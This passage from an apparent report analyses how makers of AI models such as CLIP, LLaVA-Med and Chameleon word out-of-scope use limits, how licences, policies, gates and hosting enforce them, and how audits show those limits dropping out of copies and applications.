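Finally, a security guard at a railway station might want to search the day's camera footage for a traveller's lost passport. CLIP's wording currently excludes this search because it is a deployed use. The exclusion is permanent if the search also counts as one of the "certain" surveillance uses. The footage comes from surveillance cameras, but the guard is looking for an object, not watching people. Whether the exclusion is temporary or permanent matters to a developer who hopes that enough testing will make deployed uses acceptable.

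After searching for the passport, the guard may want to know who picked it up, and could use the same software to look for a man in a red coat. A maker could exclude the purpose (identifying or following a person), which allows the passport search but relies on the guard to stop there. Or the maker could exclude the material (any footage from security cameras), which blocks a harmless search but is much easier to check, because anyone can find out where footage came from and few people will ever see what the guard typed. A maker who mainly worries about tracking might reasonably prefer to exclude the footage.

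Salesforce's notice is of little help in the passport case, because it leaves the developer to decide whether the scenario is high-risk. An error might mean only that the passport stays lost, or it might lead the guard to accuse the wrong person of theft. Microsoft Research's wording for LLaVA-Rad clearly rules out this use, because it excludes all non-medical images.

### Common faults

Copying is the easiest fault to spot. LAION, a German non-profit, trains open models of the CLIP type on its own data. In its *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14*, the out-of-scope section begins "As per the OpenAI models" and then repeats OpenAI's paragraphs word for word, including the claim that "our safety assessment" showed a strong need for task-specific testing. But that assessment was OpenAI's, and it covered a different model trained on different pictures. The tests LAION lists for its own model measure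 classification and retrieval, and a note in the testing section says more detail will follow. The warning may well be right, since the two models work in the same way, but LAION gives no safety test of its own to support it.

LAION could have given a better reason, one specific to this model. Elsewhere on the card, it says that the training data is uncurated and may contain disturbing material, and that it doesn't recommend the dataset for ready-made industrial products.

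LAION's *CLIP ViT-B/32 xlm roberta base*, the card for a multilingual model, omits the copied section and goes straight from the suggested uses to the training details. Someone may have left the section out because OpenAI's sentence about English wouldn't fit, but this also left out the limits on deployment and surveillance.

PLIP is a version of CLIP for microscope images of tissue. Its makers copied OpenAI's text with credit but dropped the paragraph on surveillance, which was sensible for a pathology model. They kept the explanation that results vary with the list of categories. OpenAI's bias tests used photographs of people, so a pathologist can't learn from that explanation which tumours or stains PLIP gets wrong.

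Some readers seem to overlook copied clauses, though the evidence here is a single company's article. In a comparison of CLIP versions, the software company Superlinked notes that OpenAI's cards limit its models to research, while LAION's models have the permissive MIT licence. "For commercial deployment that difference decides it," Superlinked concludes, without taking into account the exclusion that LAION copied from OpenAI's card.

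The reason given for a limit can also be true but unhelpful. In Red Hat AI's copy of the Molmo 2 card, Ai2 limits the model to research and educational use because some of its training data came with academic and non-commercial terms. That reason concerns permission, and a developer can't learn from it where the model fails. Ai2 then asks readers to review the data sources and judge whether the model suits their use, although they know much less about the data than Ai2 does. When Ai2 announced Molmo 2, it also boasted that people had deployed the first Molmo "across research, education, and industry", so a company could reasonably doubt how much Ai2 objects to commercial use.

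In LLaVA-Med's exclusion clause, Microsoft writes that it evaluated the model on "a broad set" of research benchmarks, but in the list of limitations it calls the same set "narrow" and concludes that the model isn't suitable for clinics. A reader can't tell whether more benchmarks would lift this limit, and Microsoft doesn't mention anything else that would.

Conditions can be badly worded too. Dai and colleagues say what must happen before anyone deploys QoQ-Med, but not what result would be good enough or who would judge it. Google writes that it does not intend MedGemma for use without "appropriate validation, adaptation and/or making meaningful modification". Because of the "and/or", a developer who fine-tunes the model but never validates it could claim to have met the condition, which Google surely doesn't want. The condition for Ai2's MolmoAct2 is much plainer. Developers must train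 the model further on the robot it will control.

A maker who wants a limit to be permanent doesn't need to state a condition for lifting it, but should give a reason that will last. OpenAI would have done better to write "We do not want anyone to track people with this model" than to cite a shortage of testing norms, which could be temporary.

### How developers write these sections

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Most worked on language models, and at least two worked with images. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes, and nine developers also let the researchers analyse their published documents.

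Many developers found it hard to say what their models were for. One had earlier built a model that detects empathy in text, and he could state its purpose properly. With a large language model, he said, "You can't specifically say it should be used for this purpose." He found it no easier to list misuses, which he called "a speculative guess", because anyone can download the model and he sees little of what they do with it. He tried the model out with colleagues and often consulted his company's legal consultants, who told him of misuses he hadn't thought of.

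Another developer's team wrote a single disclaimer and pasted it into every card, so that people would know "we are not liable for anything". Some developers were unwilling to describe appropriate use at all because they wondered whether doing so would make them accountable for misuse. One of them said that "the documentation doesn't prevent any risk" and wanted a licence that would free him from responsibility.

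The developers who made an effort got little in return. One documented ethical considerations at length but never received any feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another developer's team worked with an ethics team that tried to provoke offensive output and helped write the section on risks. People told him the section was good but that they didn't find it necessary.

This helps explain the copying. A developer who can't see later uses, hears nothing from readers and worries about liability has good reason to borrow text from a large laboratory, because the laboratory's lawyers have presumably read it.

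Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The participants had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do, and the average card may get even less thought than theirs. Tang and colleagues interviewed only people who write documentation, so they couldn't find out whether better clauses change what users do.

### One clause rewritten

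LLaVA-Med's exclusion is a good one to repair, because much of the missing material is elsewhere on the same card. Microsoft rules out "any deployed use case", commercial or otherwise, and explains that it intends the model and its evaluations only for research and not for deployed use. This is close to saying that the model is not for deployment because it is not for deployment. A stronger version might read:

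> This model is for researchers who want to reproduce our results or study how models answer questions about biomedical images. Do not use it, or any model made from it, in a working product or service, paid or free. In particular, do not use it to diagnose a patient, choose a treatment, decide whose scan a doctor reads first, or draft a report for a patient's record, even if a clinician checks the result. You may run experiments on stored images if they cannot affect anyone's care. We set this limit because we tested the model on only a few research benchmarks. We trained it on English text and on figures from journal articles, which may show more extreme cases than a hospital normally sees. We have not measured how often it is wrong on ordinary patients' scans. We will reconsider the limit for a particular task when someone has published error rates for that task on new patients at two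 or more hospitals. The limit stands until we change this notice. We last reviewed it on (date) and will review it again by (date).

This wording is several times as long as the original, but it settles more cases. The radiologist can't use the model for the signed report but can use it on old X-rays in an experiment. The hospital's search tool is also excluded, even for the lecturer, because it is a working service. A maker who wanted to allow searches for teaching would have to add a sentence.

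The two-hospital requirement is only an example, and the right evidence depends on how much harm an error could do. Setting a review date also commits somebody to doing the review. A laboratory that doesn't expect to return to the model should leave out the last paragraph and call the limit permanent. If a review date passes without a review, readers can't tell whether the limit still applies, which is already the problem with OpenAI's "currently".

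## Choosing what carries the limit: card, policy, licence, gate or withheld part

After settling the wording of a limit, a model's maker has to decide where to put it. The mildest option is a paragraph on the model card, which anyone can ignore. The strictest is to keep the model on the maker's own servers and cut off people who misuse it. Several kinds of document and barrier fall between these, and the stricter ones usually hinder honest researchers too.

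An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, but it is binding only if a contract or licence makes it so. A research-only licence permits research but not commercial or other deployed use. A behavioural-use licence allows general use but forbids listed purposes, and it requires later users to accept the same list. In a gated release, people must identify themselves or accept terms before they can download the model.

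| Where the limit sits | Effect on a willing reader | Effect on an unwilling reader | Cost to legitimate researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on the model card | Learns the limit and the reasons, after opening the card | None | Almost none |
| Acceptable use policy | Can check a plan against a list | None without a binding agreement | Small, unless the list also covers research on misuse |
| Research-only licence | Keeps the model out of products | Some legal risk, if the maker finds out | Doubt about company laboratories and other mixed work |
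| Behavioural-use licence | Can build most products, and passes the list on | Some legal risk, if the maker finds out | Time spent reading unfamiliar terms |
| Gated release | Meets the terms before downloading | Has to give false details or find another copy | Personal details, delay, sometimes a refusal |
| Withheld component | Can't use the missing function by accident | Has to restore the function or find someone who has | Can't study the missing function |
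| Maker's own service | Works within the maker's settings | Can lose access, if the maker notices | Can't inspect the weights or be sure of repeating a result |

The order is approximate. A research-only licence excludes far more uses than a behavioural-use licence, and a gate that nobody checks may be weaker than a licence whose owner is willing to sue.

### When the card and the licence disagree

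A model card can do little to limit use when the licence permits what the card excludes, as with CLIP. OpenAI's card for CLIP excludes every deployed use, commercial or not. But its code repository has the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The licence therefore permits a developer to sell a photo-search product that the card rules out.

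Strictly, the licence and the card don't contradict each other, because a model's maker can permit a use in the licence and still say on the card that the model isn't fit for it. But OpenAI doesn't explain this on the card, and "out of scope" sounds more like a rule than a warning.

Some developers are unsure whether they may use CLIP commercially. In *Question regarding CLIP's model open-sourceness and commerciality*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a self-described beginner wanted to search text and images together and couldn't tell whether CLIP was allowed. Someone replied that the licence permits commercial use and that the card "just mentions that they haven't assessed commercial applications", which is much milder than the card's actual exclusion. The beginner then asked about a multilingual version of CLIP and was told it was allowed because it has Apache 2.0, another permissive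 licence. Nobody mentioned testing, although OpenAI's advice on image search (test it thoroughly, on a fixed set of categories) was written for projects very like this one. A later poster pasted in the whole exclusion and asked again whether commercial use was allowed.

Vendors have mostly treated CLIP as free for commercial use. In January 2024 a user called dchichkov asked Fireworks AI, in *How can the model be commercial, if it is using OpenAI CLIP?*, how it could offer a commercial assistant built on CLIP's encoder. Fireworks replied that "we believe CLIP itself is under MIT license". dchichkov answered that the MIT licence seemed to cover only the code, quoted the card's exclusion and asked, "Not legally binding?" The thread has no reply to that. Roboflow's *CLIP*, a page for customers of a computer-vision company, describes the model as free for commercial use with no "field-of-use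 limits" and doesn't mention the card's exclusion.

A licence on a model's code can leave the terms for its weights unclear. In September 2026 the company Cubert posted an exact copy of one version of CLIP and tagged its licence as "unknown". Cubert's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026) explains that OpenAI put the MIT licence on the repository but published no separate licence statement for the weights, and that OpenAI's own copies on Hugging Face have no licence tag. When Li0ness, in *License?*, asked about the terms of a repackaged CLIP, the maintainer could only "suspect" that OpenAI's licence applied.

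If the MIT licence doesn't cover the weights, vendors and researchers alike may lack permission to use them. They may also not need permission. Chae and colleagues note that copyright protects human authorship, so trained weights may not qualify for it, though no precedent has settled this. The vendors' reading is probably safe in practice, since OpenAI distributes the weights through the MIT-licensed code. But the vendors are wrong to treat permission to sell a product as sufficient, because OpenAI's warning was about whether the product would work.

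OpenAI could have prevented most of this with two sentences: "The MIT licence permits commercial use of the code and the weights. We advise against deploying the model until you have tested it with your own pictures and list of categories." If OpenAI wanted to forbid deployment, it needed a different licence.

There are other cases like CLIP. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2024) published Kevin Klyman's list of models without an acceptable use policy. Several had an Apache or MIT licence, and some of their makers had stated a limit only on the model card. One card describes a model as "not intended for deployment" without further training, a condition that the licence doesn't impose.

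### Policies, and how many models have one

Makers often try to fix this by publishing an acceptable use policy beside a permissive licence. Chae and colleagues explain why this tends to fail. A permissive licence only grants rights, so it works without the user's agreement, but a policy restricts those rights, which generally requires agreement or at least proper notice. Apache 2.0 also grants its rights broadly and unconditionally and lists all its conditions for redistribution, so none of its terms bring in a limit posted on another web page. A maker also can't add "no surveillance" to the licence and still call it open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition bars discrimination between fields of use.

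Alibaba has a usage policy that deals with high-risk uses, but it releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy on their cards. A developer could read everything that comes with a model without learning that the policy exists.

To find out how common each document is, Chae and colleagues took the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They recorded whether each had a model card, a link to an acceptable use policy and a licence, and they counted safety-related words on the cards. Their main figures were:

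| What the model had | Number out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

In their policy figure, Chae and colleagues counted all 96 Qwen models as having no policy, because the cards and licences don't mention Qwen's policy. Counting them as having one would nearly double the figure, to 40.4%. The lower figure better reflects what a reader of the card would come across.

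They also report that popular models aren't documented in more depth than less popular ones. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in depth, while who developed the model mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google scored high, and Qwen's scored low.

"Depth" here means the number of safety-related words, and the word list is too loose. It includes "capabilities" under chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and "availability" under information security, so a card that describes a model's coding capabilities is counted as mentioning weapons. The 256 cards that Chae and colleagues place in the weapons category therefore can't all be warnings about weapons. The sample also contains only very popular models, so it can't show how they compare with obscure ones. It is safer to conclude only that, within the top 500, models with more downloads don't tend to have cards with more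 safety vocabulary. The counts of policies and licences are more reliable because they don't depend on the word list.

### Research-only licences

A research-only licence removes the conflict that CLIP has, because the licence itself permits only research. Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024), for a model that handles both images and text, is a fairly complete example. It allows only "Noncommercial Research Uses" of the model and its outputs. Anyone who passes on the model, or something made from it, must use the same terms and include a copy of them. Meta can end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. Whether a court would enforce such terms is a separate question.

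The definition of non-commercial research use is broader than the name suggests. It covers use "related to research, development, education, processing, or analysis", provided that the main aim isn't money or commercial advantage. A charity with a free photo-search service could try to argue that the service is processing, though it would have trouble calling it research. A company scientist who tests the model to decide whether to build something similar is plainly doing research, but the main aim may be commercial. An honest scientist in that position will probably ask a lawyer or choose another model.

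Sometimes a licence is stricter than the card. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models for Central Kurdish under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. The makers had little choice, because the writers and narrators of their source audiobooks had given permission on those terms. But the card "invites a use whose permissibility under its own terms is unclear", so each user has to work out alone whether that use is allowed. One project states in its documentation that it runs the models unmodified, apparently because of the licence. The paper recommends licensing the recordings, transcripts, weights and code separately, which would also have helped CLIP's users somewhat.

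### Behavioural-use licences

Many makers are happy to see their model in products and only want to forbid certain uses. Behavioural-use licences, often called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), are meant for them. The idea dates from 2018 and spread quickly after the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted it in 2022.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, measured how widely RAIL licences had spread on Hugging Face. They covered 1% of licensed model repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024, when 174,163 repositories had a licence. By then only Apache was more common, but RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. The repository count also overstates how many people chose a RAIL licence. Text-to-image models were the most common type to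 have one, and many of them were probably versions of Stable Diffusion, whose makers had to keep the original model's licence terms.

The same researchers sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Nearly all the licences forbid discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Fewer cover medicine, and the medical clause is much less strict than the exclusions on medical model cards. It forbids clinical decisions by a system without accreditation, but makes exceptions for internal research with independent oversight and for use overseen by a medical professional. A radiologist who corrects and signs a draft report from LLaVA-Rad would go against Microsoft Research's model card but would comply with this clause.

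The surveillance clause is also narrow, covering only live biometric identification in public places by law enforcement. It wouldn't cover a railway guard searching yesterday's footage for a man in a red coat. A maker who wants to carry over a broad exclusion from a card therefore can't rely on the standard clauses. Another clause is too broad. It forbids military surveillance "including any research related to military surveillance", which would stop an academic from measuring how well a model tracks people in order to warn about it.

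McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had used these licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". To address this, the researchers proposed a common core of clauses with optional additions for fields such as medicine, which developers would put together by answering questions in a software tool.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) built a tool for making licences and report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that people used it to make 308 licences in about 14 months. The research-only type was the most popular, so there is demand for research limits with legal wording, at least among people who seek out such a tool.

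The wider trend is less favourable to RAIL licences than the early figures suggested. By May 2025 RAIL's share on Hugging Face was 12.1%, against 61.5% for open-source licences. If both studies calculated the share among licensed models, RAIL's share halved while the number of RAIL models grew from 41,700 to about 78,000. Some well-known developers have also moved away from use restrictions. DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, and Ai2 dropped them from its training dataset Dolma. Microsoft's Phi models have an open-source licence and a separate request to think carefully about high-risk uses. This is much the same arrangement as CLIP's, with milder wording.

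One reason may be that custom terms put off the people who intend to obey them. TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, a trade article, warns that one-off licences create "direct compliance risk" for company lawyers, who already know what Apache 2.0 means. People willing to break the terms have less reason to worry about them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence explicitly prohibited, as a sign that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. Restrictive terms can also be lost before a model reaches the user. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application dropped them.

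### A proposal to join the documents

Chae and colleagues want makers to publish a card, a policy and a licence as a matching set instead of choosing between them. The card would hold the information, the policy would list the forbidden uses, and the licence would make the policy binding.

Their card template has spaces for a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, the models it descends from, its known failures and the date of the next review. Makers fill it in with observed results, such as a model refusing 95% of direct harmful requests, instead of a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. They also have to state whether the licence's restrictions reflect the limitations on the card, and explain any mismatch. Under this requirement, OpenAI would have had to either explain CLIP's MIT licence or change it.

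The licence is Apache 2.0 rewritten to cover models and their outputs rather than software, with the policy attached as an exhibit. The owner can end the licence after a serious breach, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the licence too. But the attached policy is the one Meta wrote for its Llama 4 models, which is mainly about harm, illegality and deception. It wouldn't keep a research prototype out of an ordinary product such as a photo archive. A maker who wanted to prevent such use would have to add a clause, which would in effect make the licence research-only.

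Chae and colleagues answer four objections, one of which is that compulsory disclosure, like nutrition labels and privacy notices, costs a lot and informs few people. They reply that those notices were for consumers, whereas the readers here are technically capable, and that weak voluntary measures may bring heavier regulation. Their first reply assumes that capable people will read the documents, and not all readers are experts, as the beginner on the CLIP forum shows. The burden on writers seems to be the bigger problem. The template has dozens of boxes, and some developers Tang and colleagues interviewed were pasting the same disclaimer into every card.

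Makers also have an incentive to describe their own models favourably. Chae and colleagues accept this but argue that selective reporting is harder to keep up across three documents that have to agree, especially with outside audits. Requiring the documents to agree helps only if somebody compares them.

They concede that breaches are hard to detect and that cross-border lawsuits are hard to win. They would add other pressures to comply, such as consent screens at download, user reports, reputation and removal by hosting sites. Of these, consent screens are the easiest for a maker to set up alone.

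The last objection is that restrictions could discourage research. Chae and colleagues reply that clear rules reduce legal doubt, and the case of the Kurdish speech models supports this, since vague terms were already a burden there. But Chae and colleagues' licence clause has no exception for research, so someone who prompts a model for forbidden content to test it would have to hope the policy allows it. They haven't tested whether the combined documents reduce misuse. They suggest comparing misuse rates across models over time, but admit that cause would be hard to establish.

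### Gated releases

People can download a model without seeing its card or licence, and a gate solves that problem. Users on Hugging Face often get through a gate just by agreeing to share their username and email address, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Meta asked for more with Chameleon. Its form has fields for first and last name, date of birth, country and affiliation, determines the visitor's location from their IP address, and includes a box for accepting the terms.

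This gives the maker a record of agreement, which a policy on a separate web page doesn't, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the terms. In the copy of Meta's licence hosted by the software company Wind River, the definition of the acceptable use policy still has an instruction to insert a link where the link should be. The address appears in a later clause, but a user checking the policy before accepting it could easily give up before finding it.

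A gate is easy to get round. The form for Meta's Chameleon takes the name and affiliation as free text, so a false answer looks the same as a true one. The smaller Chameleon model had 19,933 downloads in a single month, so checking every answer by hand would be a large job, even allowing for repeated and automatic downloads. The licence also lets users redistribute the model under the same terms and doesn't require a gate, so someone could post an ungated copy as long as they included the licence.

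A gate makes a model somewhat harder for researchers to use. Cubert made its copy of CLIP partly so that its customers wouldn't each need a Hugging Face account and access token, and CLIP isn't even gated. Automated experiments stop at a sign-in page, and some people have good reasons not to give a company their date of birth. *Beyond the Binary* suggests a stricter gate for the most capable models, with downloads only for researchers whose credentials someone has verified. That would stop people who give a false name, but it might also stop students and independent researchers. For a small image encoder, the burden of checking could well outweigh the harm it prevents.

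### The part Meta left out of Chameleon

Chameleon was designed to take in and produce any mixture of text and images. In June 2024 Meta (2024) released versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters that accept both but produce only text, and withheld the image generation model. In explaining the decision, Meta said it had tuned the released models for safety and taken steps to develop them responsibly, but recognized that "risks remain", without naming them.

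These models also had the research-only licence and the gate, so Meta used three barriers at once. Its announcements were less careful. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, the version for the general public, mentions the release of "key components" and invites readers to imagine creating "an entirely new scene" from text and images, but doesn't mention that the released models can't produce images. ImageBind's launch post similarly advertised more than its card allowed.

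Leaving out a function limits even developers who skip the card, the policy and the licence, because the model they get outputs only text. It also limits researchers who wanted to study how one model writes and draws together. Meta hoped that the release would encourage new methods of detection and mitigation, but it left anyone who wanted to detect Chameleon's images without any to work with.

The licence forbids users to "enable functionality disabled by Meta", so Meta evidently thought somebody might try. The following month, in *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) published a version of Chameleon that generates images. They released it under the same licence, for research use only, and warned that they hadn't aligned its image output for safety.

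The research-only limit therefore outlasted the technical barrier, at least in that release. The case shows that a maker shouldn't treat a disabled function as absent when deciding whether the weights are safe to publish. It isn't evidence that anyone misused the images, and one case can't show how often withheld functions return.

A more durable option is to avoid teaching the model the unwanted ability. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it calls the technical safeguards for such models immature overall. The maker has to decide on this before training, long before anyone drafts a model card. It also poorly suits the limits discussed here, because it removes the ability for every user. A model that had never seen a chest X-ray would be useless both to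 a radiologist and to a researcher studying how models read X-rays.

### Keeping the model on the maker's servers

A maker who hosts a model can enforce a limit directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the host's options: monitoring use, capping requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, withdrawing access and shutting the model down. The maker loses all of these controls over any copy that somebody downloads. OpenAI could only write on a card that face recognition was "always out-of-scope", but Microsoft has used its control as a host to restrict it. McDuff and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that Microsoft offers its face service only to customers it manages.

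A host could also have enforced OpenAI's advice about testing CLIP by accepting only lists of categories that had passed a test. It could have rejected, for example, a list for photographs of people that left out "child". But the host wouldn't see what a customer did with the scores, and a request to match a picture with "man in a red coat" would look the same whether it came from a fashion archive or from someone following a stranger.

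For a research prototype, though, hosting defeats much of the purpose of the release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists reproducible research, independent auditing and private local use among the benefits of open weights, and argues for withholding weights only for the most capable systems. A hospital that may not send scans to an outside company couldn't test a hosted medical model on its own patients' scans. If the maker updates or closes the service, nobody can repeat an experiment that used the old version.

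A maker who can't decide between hosting a model and offering it for download should probably host it first, because it can still be released for download a year later, once outsiders have tested it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can recall every copy of published weights. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

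## Checking whether the limit is passed on to copies and applications

A model's maker can't control what other people publish with their copies, but anyone can check whether those copies, and the applications built on them, still include the original limit. Researchers have done this for licences on a very large scale. Intended-use statements are harder to count because makers word them so differently, so the surest way to check one is to trace it by hand through the copies and applications.

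### How to trace a limit

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the copies and derivatives. Hugging Face draws a family tree for each model from the base models that uploaders declare. Uploaders can leave this out, so it helps to search for the model's name as well. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies exact copies even under another name.
2. Compare each card and licence label with the original, one clause at a time. Note whether the new maker kept, softened, dropped or contradicted the clause, and which parts of the model the new maker changed. A limit that concerns an unchanged part presumably still applies. Look in subfolders too. In Hugging Face's *PandaGPT*, a file listing for the assistant built on ImageBind, the ImageBind folder contains a model card and a licence as well as the readme.
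3. Find applications that call the model. Search GitHub for the model's full identifier, such as "openai/clip-vit-base-patch32", and then check that the code really loads the model.
4. Read each application's notices, including its licence file, its readme and whatever its users see on screen. Record whether the application contains the weights or downloads them from the original page, because this affects what the developer has to pass on.

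The check in the third step removes a fair number of false matches. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found Python files that named a Hugging Face model in 194,674 GitHub repositories (software projects), but could confirm that the code loaded one in only 167,959. A file may, for example, name a model only in a comment. Code search also can't find private software, and a search limited to Python will miss most phone apps.

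### One chain from CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP in several sizes, and the chain here starts with ViT-B/32. Its Hugging Face page, *clip vit base patch32*, has the same intended-use section as the larger version's page. The section lists AI researchers as the main users and deployed use as out of scope.

CLIP is also packaged for Sentence Transformers, a software library for making embeddings. A user called mario-d-robot uploaded a copy of this package as *clip-ViT-B-32*. Its page has installation instructions, sample code, a link to an image-search guide and an accuracy figure of 63.3% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, but no limits on use. OpenAI's reasons for the limits still apply because the model is the same, but a programmer who starts from this page won't see the limits.

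DeepInfra, a hosting company, charges half a cent per million tokens to run the Sentence Transformers package. Its description of *clip-ViT-B-32* lists image search, classification and clustering as applications and mentions the ImageNet scores. The description reads like a summary of the package's own page, and if it is, the writer may never have read OpenAI's model card.

Another company, Opper, resells DeepInfra's service. The identifier that customers put in their code for Opper's *clip-ViT-B-32* includes the names of DeepInfra and Sentence Transformers but not OpenAI's. Opper also provides text to paste into a coding agent, which then sets up the connection. A customer could add CLIP to a product this way without reading anything about the model. As a reseller, Opper could watch for misuse, but its entry for abuse monitoring is "No classifier".

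Another CLIP derivative, Sentence Transformers' *clip-ViT-B-32-multilingual-v1*, works in more than 50 languages. Its developers trained a new text encoder to imitate CLIP's and left the image encoder unchanged. They suggest using the model to search large image collections. Its card has no out-of-scope section, and the model had 85,705 downloads in a month.

This derivative is the multilingual model that the beginner on Hugging Face's forum asked about, and Sentence Transformers labels it Apache 2.0. OpenAI's English-only limit needed rewriting for it because the new text encoder was trained in other languages. But the card has no accuracy figures by language, so someone searching in Thai can't tell how much worse the results will be. Replacing the text encoder also doesn't obviously make the model less sensitive to its list of categories.

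Queryable, a photo-search app for Apple devices, uses CLIP more directly, through the ViT-B/32 model. In the app's GitHub readme, the developer allows readers to use Queryable in their own products, but not to simply change its appearance and list it on the App Store. In the readme's disclaimer, the developer apologizes for their Swift code but does not mention CLIP's intended use.

Cubert documented its exact copy of a larger CLIP model more carefully than most, giving the source, date, checksum and full licence text, but it left out OpenAI's limits on use. Its customers' software runs offline from a saved copy of the weights, so it never needs to connect to OpenAI's page. Cubert offers "CLIP-based approaches" among the models that customers can build into their work on *CUVIS.AI*, its product page for software that analyses images with many more colour bands than an ordinary photograph.

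Other repackagers contradict the limit. *English clip_vit_large_patch14 CLIPForZeroShotClassification from openai* (2024), a page for the data-processing library Spark NLP, credits OpenAI with training the model and advertises the "production-readiness" of the library's version.

Some people pass the warning on. At least one re-upload of CLIP keeps OpenAI's out-of-scope section, and LAION and the makers of PLIP copied most of it for their own models. The person who converted ViT-B/32 to another file format for Hugging Face's *CLIP VITB32* wrote a milder warning. It says similarity scores shouldn't be the only evidence for someone's identity or intent, so the station guard could still search camera footage for the man in the red coat as long as something else confirmed the match.

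These examples show that a limit on use can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A programmer who writes a new page naturally includes what the next programmer needs to run the model, which doesn't include the limit. Such examples are easy to find for a model as popular as CLIP, so they can't show how often limits disappear.

### The licence audits

Licences are easier to count because most have standard names. Jewitt and colleagues published an audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, in September 2025. They collected details of 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They then searched GitHub for Python code that loaded these models, and confirmed that about 136,000 repositories used 6,999 of them. They identified each repository's licences with ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts.

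This gave them 362,424 links between a model and an application. The two licences conflicted under their rules in 128,568 of these (35.5%). In about 97% of the conflicts, the model had some kind of restrictive licence and the application had a permissive one.

In *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model and then to an application. Permissive licences carried through to the application in 95.1% of cases, while every type of licence with stronger obligations did so in under 7%.

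The table shows how often applications in the two audits kept the model's type of licence. "Machine-learning licence" covers behavioural-use licences such as RAIL and company licences such as Meta's for Llama. A copyleft licence requires people who share modified versions to keep the same terms.

| Model's licence | Applications that kept it | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
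| Copyleft | 25.3% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
| Machine-learning licence | 0.4% | *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
| Copyleft | 39.0% | *Don't Trust the Label* |
| Machine-learning licence | 4.2% | *Don't Trust the Label* |

Copyleft licences were passed on much more often than machine-learning licences in both audits, even though they place substantial demands on developers. Programmers have worked with copyleft for decades and have tools that check for it, but they have no comparable tools for a ban on surveillance or medical decisions. Familiarity therefore seems to matter at least as much as how strict the terms are. Some of the matches are also coincidental, since a developer may choose a copyleft licence without having looked at the model's licence.

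The two figures for machine-learning licences, 0.4% and 4.2%, differ by about a factor of ten, partly because they cover different models. *Don't Trust the Label* covers only models whose makers declare their training data, which are 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. These makers may attract more careful users, or just different ones. The 4.2% also leaves out chains in which the dataset, the model or the application has no known licence.

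The other cause is that the audits counted different things. The 2025 audit counted links between models and applications, while the 2026 audit counted whole chains, so a single application appears once for every dataset behind its model. Suppose one model has 20 declared datasets and two applications, one of which keeps the licence. Another model has one dataset and 98 applications, none of which keep it. For these same 100 applications, the share that keeps the licence is 1% when counted by links (1 of 100) and 14% when counted by chains (20 of 138).

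Jewitt and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributes. The higher figure isn't evidence that developers became more careful between the two audits, and both figures are very low.

### Why a missing label may not be a breach

The main objection to these audits is that developers can license their own application code freely while the model it uses stays under its original terms. For example, Cubert releases the code for its *Collaborative Framework for Hyperspectral Intelligence* under Apache 2.0 but keeps its copy of CLIP elsewhere with a separate licence tag, so the Apache label on the code doesn't apply to CLIP.

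Many applications don't contain a model. The audits looked for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name, and such code usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. The user then gets the model from its maker's page, under the maker's terms. The developer has only published instructions for downloading the model, so may have nothing to pass on.

One of Jewitt and colleagues' own findings supports the objection. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* reports that 81.5% of repositories that use companies' hosted models also have permissive licences. These developers were licensing their own code, not the companies' models, and developers who use open-weight models may well be doing the same.

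The 35.5% also depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. Under rules based on the European Commission's licensing tool, only 3.2% of the links conflicted, and under rules from an earlier study, 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably argue that the older rules miss terms peculiar to machine-learning licences. But one rule, on steps from a machine-learning licence to a permissive one, produces 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without those, the rate would be about 5%.

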